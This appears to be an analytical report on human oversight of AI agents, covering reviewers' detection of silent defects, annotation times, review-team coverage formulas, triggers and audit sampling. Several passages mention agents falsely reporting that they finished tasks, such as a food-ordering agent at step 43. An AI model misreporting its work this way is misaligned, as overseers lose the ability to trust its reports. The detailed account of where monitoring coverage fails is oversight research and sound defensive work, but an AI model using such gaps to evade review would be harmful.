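*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, tested people on finished code. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect that the task's automatic checks missed. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure that made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem.

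In one task, for example, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 for the defects they fixed and 4.1 for the ones they didn't, so a manager could not have used these ratings to decide which code needed a second look.

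The researchers write that participants readily identified visible failures, but give no detection rate or confidence rating for them. The experiment made these failures hard to ignore, because participants weren't supposed to move on until the checks passed. People may respond differently to a warning they can dismiss. The paper also gives no separate figures for correct code, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate or d'.

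Very few people failed to check at all. The researchers followed each of the 71 cases through the steps needed to fix a silent defect:

| What participants did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
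| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the defect. Many people re-ran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant. More time or a larger screen probably wouldn't have helped in those cases, because they had already found the evidence.

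The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, but fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes in only 1 of 12. Their average confidence in the gym-class task was still 4.1. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

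Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Fixing a defect takes time too, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more. Participants also spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A review tool that measured effort by clicks and key presses could therefore misclassify careful reviewers as idle.

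Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more likely to lead them to the defect. Reviewers can apparently get better at this quite quickly, though the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, because every participant got both.

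### How long a review takes

Researchers who build tests for AI models often pay people to label agent sessions by hand, and some report how long the work took. For *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists read written traces of agents handling customer-service requests and data-analysis tasks. They checked only the errors that AI models had already flagged, so searching each trace from scratch would presumably have taken longer. *Counsel* also cites an earlier project in which people took about two hours to annotate an agent's attempt at a software problem that an experienced engineer could be expected to solve in about one hour.

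In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people independently label each of 1,128 agent sessions on websites, phones and desktop computers. The annotators were computer-science graduate students who had tried out the software first. They stepped through every screenshot along with the agent's written reasoning and actions, decided whether the agent had succeeded, and wrote down why. The project took about 800 hours, including time senior researchers spent on disputed cases, so annotators averaged less than about 14 minutes per session.

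Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected screen videos, screenshots and action logs for *AGENTHORIZON*. The recordings show professional annotators, not agents, carrying out tasks in desktop applications. The company that employed the annotators reported 2,677.5 hours of review for 850 recordings, or about 3 hours and 9 minutes each. The videos total 166 hours. The paper implies, but doesn't quite state, that these are videos of the same 850 recordings. If so, the average video lasted just under 12 minutes, and the project used about 16 hours of review for every hour of video.

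| Work | Material | Average time per session |
|---|---|---|
| Check errors flagged by AI in customer service | Written trace | 20 minutes |
| Check errors flagged by AI in data analysis | Written trace | 30 minutes |
| Decide whether an agent succeeded | Screenshots and text | Under 14 minutes per reader |
| Check a recording against a similar but different instruction | Recording of a person | 15 minutes |
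| All review of a recording | Recording of a person | 3 hours 9 minutes |

The 16 to 1 ratio covers three stages of review, including extra passes that the company added while calibrating its reviewers, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to watch a video. The 15-minute stage is a better guide to a single check, and it took about 1.3 times as long as the average video. The 15 minutes may be an allowance rather than a measured time, since the company reported round figures for each stage.

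These totals also don't show what happens when one person reviews agents for hours without a break, because they combine the work of many people over many days. None of the studies described here measured how well people detect problems while watching agent recordings for hours at a time. The three Magentic-UI studies lasted only an hour per person, including interviews. Annotation projects could collect this evidence with little extra effort by comparing labels from the start and end of a shift, as researchers did with mammograms.

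### Success, failure and the step that went wrong

In 75% of sessions, Sun and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on whether the agent had succeeded. Three people who guessed at random and called about 43% of sessions successes would all agree about 26% of the time. If the annotators were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, 75% agreement implies that each was right about 91% of the time.

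The reviewers' real accuracy was probably somewhat lower than 91%, because reviewers tend to misjudge the same sessions. In many of the hardest sessions, the agent said it had finished a task when it hadn't. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 difficult sessions and found that 18 had the wrong label. The 91% figure also comes from people who had to look at every screenshot and defend their verdict in writing, which few ordinary users would do.

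In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 22 graduate students the harder task of finding the root cause of failed sessions from written traces, which averaged 156 steps. The root cause was the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. The students already knew that the agent had failed.

For 310 pairs of labels, the two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time. They were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time and more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Many sessions involved several AI models with different roles, such as planning the work or carrying it out. The annotators agreed on which role was responsible in 66.1% of pairs.

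The 75% and 40.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because a success verdict has two possible answers and a 156-step trace has 156. Two people choosing steps at random would agree less than 1% of the time, so 40.3% is impressive. But a developer needs the right step to fix the agent, and two careful readers will often choose different ones.

Locating an error is harder partly because the steps after it can look correct. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent planning a trip treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. It used the wrong figure in later steps, and its own checks didn't catch the mistake. It did correct a separate mistake in the food and activities budget, which could make a reader think it had checked the whole budget. Someone who compares the final plan with the room price can see that the total is wrong, but to find where the agent went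 wrong, they have to work backwards through many steps that are consistent with one another.

The delay before an error becomes visible makes this worse. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failures by six computer-use agents. Of the annotated errors, 78.1% became evident three or more steps after their cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. One agent, asked to order a user's usual meal from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen, failed to open the order history at step 3. The error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

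Reviewers also have to decide whether the agent repaired an early mistake and whether the mistake contributed to the failure, which they wouldn't need to do just to judge whether the agent succeeded. If one model gave another a bad instruction, Zhang and colleagues' rules put the root cause at the instruction, but a reader could easily blame the model that followed it.

People agree more when someone else has already pointed to a step. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators judged whether each error flagged by AI was real and whether the AI's explanation was right. Their agreement was about 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though this figure comes from only 15 sessions.

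Judging success is easier than finding the cause, but it can still be difficult. In one of Lù and colleagues' recordings, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon. The person then recoloured and exported the logo as requested, so the finished file looked fine to anyone who didn't compare its shapes with the instruction. Although the people who made the recordings were trying to follow the instructions exactly, the project excluded 327 of the 850 recordings from its set of successes because reviewers had concerns they couldn't resolve.

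A review team could therefore first check whether each session succeeded, and look for the cause of a failure only when it has to fix something. It should treat the suspected step as a starting point. If the cause matters a lot, two people should look for it separately before comparing answers.

### Agent design and useful intervention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agent design degrades human oversight, and some of the evidence supports them. Magentic-UI's users found its traces long and repetitive, and its improved display made them more confident in wrong answers. *Looks Fine to Me* also includes interviews with 12 regular AI users. One described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another rarely looked at what the agent was doing unless something stopped working. The paper cites studies of software development, including one that Passi co-wrote, in which agents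 did much of the work while developers remained responsible for reviewing, steering and accepting it. These developers have to judge code that they didn't write and may not have followed closely.

But low detection rates alone don't show that agent design is the cause. None of these experiments compared people reviewing an agent's work with people reviewing the same work by a person. Donald, Donald and Thatcher's CCTV viewers also detected only half of their targets, with no agent involved. The third Magentic-UI study is a better test of design because it changed the display but kept the same kind of task. People caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays, though design might still matter in ways that a test of one new display with 12 people couldn't show.

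There is also evidence that people help agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites several studies in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. In one of them, by Shao and colleagues, this held for both real and simulated users. People in such systems can edit plans, answer questions and take over the browser. These skills are different from finding a hidden error in finished work, so people can be useful to an agent during a task and still be unreliable at checking the result.

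A visible failure may also make people briefly more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants did no better overall on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). If the effect is real, it is another reason to spread planted faults through the day.

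People who watch an agent live may still not intervene in time. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent assumed that the family visiting the aquarium lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because they happened to be looking at the right moment and the other because the agent raised the question. Both asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to provide it. Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, so few people would probably watch closely enough to catch such an assumption by chance.

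An agent that asks questions doesn't depend on someone watching it, but one that asked about every small choice would be exhausting to use. The researchers suggest that the agent ask only about important decisions and list its other assumptions for the person to check afterwards. Participants liked these lists, and two used them to find errors. But the researchers wrote the lists themselves, and a working product would need software that could do it as well.

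## How much agent work a review team can cover

A reviewer who catches half the mistakes in the sessions they watch will catch far fewer than half of all mistakes, because most sessions go unwatched. If a company's agents produce 600 hours of recordings a day, three full-time reviewers who choose recordings at random will catch about one bad event in 40. With a good trigger, one reviewer could catch 40% of bad sessions in under two hours a day, if the trigger also shows which part of each recording to watch.

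### Coverage and the chance of catching an event

Suppose the agents complete 200 three-hour sessions a day, which makes 600 hours of recordings. A reviewer might spend five hours of a working day watching, and the rest on breaks, notes and meetings. At twice normal speed, a reviewer could watch ten hours of recordings in those five hours. The company would need 60 reviewers to watch everything. Three reviewers could watch 30 hours, or 5% of the total.

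The general formula for coverage is:

c = (R × h × s) / (N × T)

Here R is the number of reviewers, h is the hours each spends watching, s is the playback speed, N is the number of sessions and T is the length of each session in hours. Coverage can't exceed 1, so a higher result means the team has time to spare.

If reviewers choose sessions at random, their chance of catching a particular event is c × q, where c is the share of sessions they review and q is the detection rate. The CCTV viewers and the Magentic-UI participants achieved a q of roughly 0.5. At that rate, three reviewers covering 5% of sessions catch 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of events. If 1% of sessions are bad, or two a day, the team catches one about every 20 days.

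A review team is more likely to catch a mistake that agents keep repeating. The chance of catching it at least once in m sessions is 1 − (1 − cq)^m. At 2.5% per session, the team has an even chance after 28 sessions and a 95% chance after 119. Watching sessions at random may therefore be good enough for a minor fault that affects hundreds of sessions, but not for a serious one that happens once.

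The team could also watch a random nine minutes of every session instead of a few sessions in full. Coverage would still be 5%, and so would the chance of seeing any one event. But if a bad session contains five separate mistakes, the clips give about a 12% chance of catching at least one, compared with just under 5% for whole sessions. However, a reviewer who sees only nine minutes may not know what the agent was supposed to be doing, which would probably lower q.

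### Detection rate, speed and session length

The table shows what happens to the three-reviewer team when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Coverage | Events caught | Reviewers needed to watch everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% | 60 |
| Detection rate of 80% | 5% | 4% | 60 |
| Normal speed | 2.5% | 1.3% | 120 |
| 4× speed | 10% | 5% | 30 |
| 4× speed, detection rate of 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 30 |
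| One-hour sessions | 15% | 7.5% | 20 |
| Eight-hour sessions | 1.9% | 0.9% | 160 |
| Review takes 1.3 times as long as the recording | 1.9% | 1.0% | 156 |
| Review takes 8.7 times as long as the recording | 0.3% | 0.1% | About 1,045 |

Better detection has limited benefit because reviewers would still miss everything in the 95% of footage they don't watch. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 5% of events.

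Faster playback is worthwhile only if the extra footage covered makes up for the lower detection rate. For the doctors who watched capsule videos, going from 15 to 25 single images a second would cover 67% more footage but cut detection by about 42%. With fixed hours and more videos than they could watch, they would find slightly fewer abnormalities at the higher speed.

When review takes longer than the recording, s is less than 1. The last two rows use figures from Lù and colleagues. The 1.3 comes from their 15-minute check of each recording, and the 8.7 from the first round of quality review, which took 1.70 hours for an average recording of about 12 minutes. That round probably involved much more than watching, so 8.7 is best treated as pessimistic. Reviewers this careful presumably detect more than half of all mistakes, but even if they never missed anything they watched, three of them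 would catch only 0.3% of events.

### How long agents run

Three hours would be unusually long for most coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes. That threshold had been under 25 minutes a few months earlier, and it declined somewhat after January's peak.

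Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of Claude Code data from spring 2026, gives a median run time of one minute, the shortest its method can record. The 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94. These times include waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, so a reviewer could skip nearly all of a recording like that.

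Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. Most interactive sessions therefore probably involve only minutes of agent work. But the analysis excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Agents that run without anyone at the keyboard may work for much longer, and their recordings are the ones that most need review.

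The coverage formula leaves out the time reviewers spend reading each agent's instructions, which matters more when sessions are short. Suppose the 600 hours consist of 3,600 ten-minute sessions, and reading the instructions takes two minutes per session. Each review then takes seven minutes, including five minutes of watching at 2× speed. Three reviewers can get through about 129 sessions a day, so coverage is 3.6% instead of 5%.

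A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. People sometimes mistake this for how long the model runs. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizons for public AI models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) confirms that the update scores each task's difficulty by how long human testers took.

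According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an agent were five times faster, a task that takes a person ten hours would leave a recording of about two hours. Someone planning a review team should therefore estimate T from the agents' own logs, not from METR's figures.

### How many agents run at once

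Total running time matters more for staffing than the length of a typical session, and it can be very high when people run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. A growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at the same time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, internal users of its coding agent, Codex, at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

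The table uses the same assumptions as before, so each reviewer can watch ten hours of recordings a day. The figure for Claude Code comes from Anthropic's statement that users use it for an average of 20 hours a week, which is four hours per working day.

| People using the agents | Agent hours per person per day | Reviewers needed for every 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average Claude Code users | 4 | 40 |
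| OpenAI's research organisation | 24.8 | 248 |
| Codex users at OpenAI's 99th percentile | Over 60 | Over 600 |

These are rough estimates of how much there would be to watch. Claude Code users probably spend some of their 20 hours reading and typing. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's total includes subagents, which are agents launched by other agents to do part of a task. Subagents may have no screen of their own. But even if only a tenth of OpenAI's agent time produced video, the company would need one reviewer for every four researchers.

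The amount of agent work can also grow much faster than a review team. Before June 2026, the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was below the total hours of human labour. By mid-August, it was more than three times the human total. A fixed-size team that could watch 15% of the recordings in May would have managed less than 5% in August.

Wages may be less of an obstacle than recruitment. If reviewers earned $30 an hour and worked eight hours a day, the 60 reviewers in the first example would cost $14,400 a day, or $72 per session. OpenAI would need about two and a half reviewers per researcher, which would cost roughly $600 a day at the same wage. Its median researcher already used more than $600 of computing a day for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. But people who can follow AI research would cost far more than $30 an hour,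 and finding two or three for every researcher would be hard.

### The workload from a trigger

A trigger reduces the work. The number of sessions it flags is:

flagged sessions = N × [p × a + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of sessions that are bad, a is the share of bad sessions the trigger flags, and f is the share of good sessions it flags.

Suppose 1% of the 200 daily sessions are bad, and the trigger flags 80% of bad sessions and 5% of good ones. On an average day, it flags 1.6 bad sessions and 9.9 good ones, or 11.5 in total. At ten minutes each, they take just under two hours to review. If reviewers recognise half of the bad sessions they see, the company catches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all bad sessions. Reviewing flagged sessions finds about 125 times as many bad sessions per hour of viewing as random watching. Reviewers may do better than 50%, because about one flagged session in seven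 is bad, compared with one in 100 overall.

Most of that advantage depends on each review taking only ten minutes. A three-hour session takes an hour and a half to watch at 2× speed, so watching every flagged session in full would take more than 17 hours a day, which is more than three reviewers have. The trigger therefore has to correctly mark the suspicious part of the recording. Even then, ten minutes may be too short, since Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took 20 to 30 minutes to check the flagged errors in each trace. At that pace, the 11.5 sessions would take about four to six hours a day.

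Most of the workload comes from good sessions that the trigger flags by mistake. If only 0.1% of sessions were bad, the trigger would still flag about ten a day. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% would halve the work without missing any more bad sessions.

Lù and colleagues' tests of AI judges show how much the choice of trigger can matter. The judges decided whether a recording satisfied an instruction, and many recordings showed someone correctly following a similar but different instruction. On the harder part of the test, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the bad recordings but also 28% of the good ones when it could choose which screenshots to inspect. Qwen 3.6 27B, which saw all the screenshots at once in reduced form, rejected 62% of the bad recordings and 6% of the good ones. The table applies these rates to the 200 daily sessions.

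| Trigger | Sessions flagged per day | Review time at 10 minutes each | Bad sessions caught if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 11.5 | 1.9 hours | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 9.6 hours | 45% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 13.5 | 2.3 hours | 31% |

GPT-5.5 would catch more bad sessions than Qwen but create four times as much work for reviewers, which a team of three could manage but a single reviewer could not. Both models would probably do better on ordinary sessions, because Lù and colleagues chose recordings for this part of the test that other AI models had found difficult. The recordings also showed people at work, so they lacked typical agent failures such as crashing or getting stuck in a loop.

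Screening with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per recording, but the recordings were short. If the cost rose in proportion to length, screening 200 three-hour sessions would cost about $1,240 a day, less than a tenth of the wages for 60 reviewers.

### What an audit sample can rule out

With the trigger from the example, three reviewers would have about 13 of their 15 daily viewing hours left. They could use this time to watch eight or nine random unflagged sessions a day, to estimate how many bad sessions the trigger misses. They would find a bad session only once every 110 days or so, because the trigger leaves only about 0.4 a day among 188.5 unflagged sessions.

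Suppose the reviewers watch n random sessions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the sessions is bad, each session has a chance of p × q of being bad and recognised. The chance of finding nothing in all n sessions is:

(1 − pq)^n ≈ e^(−npq)

The reviewers' chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when npq is about 3, so it would have been below 5% if p were higher than 3/(nq). Statisticians call 3/(nq) a 95% upper confidence bound on p. With perfect detection (q = 1), it becomes 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

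| Sessions watched, none found bad | Upper bound if q = 1 | Upper bound if q = 0.5 | Viewing time at 2× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 150 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 450 hours |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1,800 hours |

The team in the example would need about 35 working days to watch 300 three-hour sessions in its spare time. It could then say that probably no more than 2% of the unflagged sessions were bad. The true rate is only 0.2%, so the audit would rule out a disastrous trigger but not a mediocre one. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would take more than six months, and by then someone would probably have changed the agents.

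An audit that finds one bad session is still useful. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which raises the upper bound for 300 sessions from 2% to about 3.2%.

The bound also depends on the detection rate, q, which the team has to measure. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of q is 0.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.73. With q at 0.27, the bound for 300 sessions is 3.7%, compared with 1% if the team assumes that reviewers catch every fault. The bound would be higher still if real faults were harder to spot than planted ones.

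The number of sessions needed for an audit sample hardly depends on how many the agents complete, which is a big advantage over general coverage. A random sample of 300 estimates the failure rate about as precisely for 200,000 sessions as for 2,000. A small team can therefore keep estimating the failure rate even when the agents complete far more sessions than it could watch.

### Delay and irreversible actions

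Reviewing a recording can't stop an action that has already happened. If reviewers catch 2.5% of bad sessions, a repeated mistake will have happened 40 times on average by the time they first catch it. With the trigger, it will have happened two or three times. Someone can correct badly named files afterwards, but nobody can recall 40 emails that revealed a customer's medical details.

Queues add to the delay. Suppose a trigger flags 12 sessions a day and the team can review ten. After 35 days, 70 sessions are waiting, and a new one has to wait a week. If recordings are kept for Microsoft's default of seven days, the software would soon start deleting them before anyone had watched them. The team could avoid this by reviewing the most serious flags first and keeping every flagged recording until someone has reviewed it.

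Approving actions in advance would prevent more harm, but many people stop approving each action once they are used to an agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. Anthropic found that new users let it proceed without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring.

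That is plausible, but Claude's classification of 500,000 interruptions suggests that people mostly stepped in to help the work along. The most common apparent reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Jellyfish Research found that in 83% of the longest turns, a person was involved no more than 30% of the time.

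Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

OpenAI reports that people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help. As people intervene less, they will probably see less of what the agent does.

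Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a company could require approval for those alone. At 40 actions per session, which is typical for Claude Code, 200 sessions a day would produce about 64 requests, which one person could handle. Three-hour sessions might have ten times as many actions. Handling 640 requests at a minute each would take nearly 11 hours and require more than two reviewers. These figures combine data from different products, so a company would need to count its own agents' actions.

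Someone who approves 640 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may also start clicking "yes" without reading. Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Limiting approval to irreversible actions avoids much of that friction. But the software then has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and it might treat a police tip form like any other web form.

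Reviewers who watch live can also stop an action in time. If each person watches four agents at once, 600 hours of agent work takes 150 hours of watching, or 30 reviewers at five hours each. That is half the number needed to watch every recording at 2× speed, but the reviewers would have to work whenever the agents did, and would miss much of what happened on the three screens they weren't looking at. For actions such as sending email, it may be cheaper to have the software hold each message for an hour so that a reviewer can check the ones a trigger flags.
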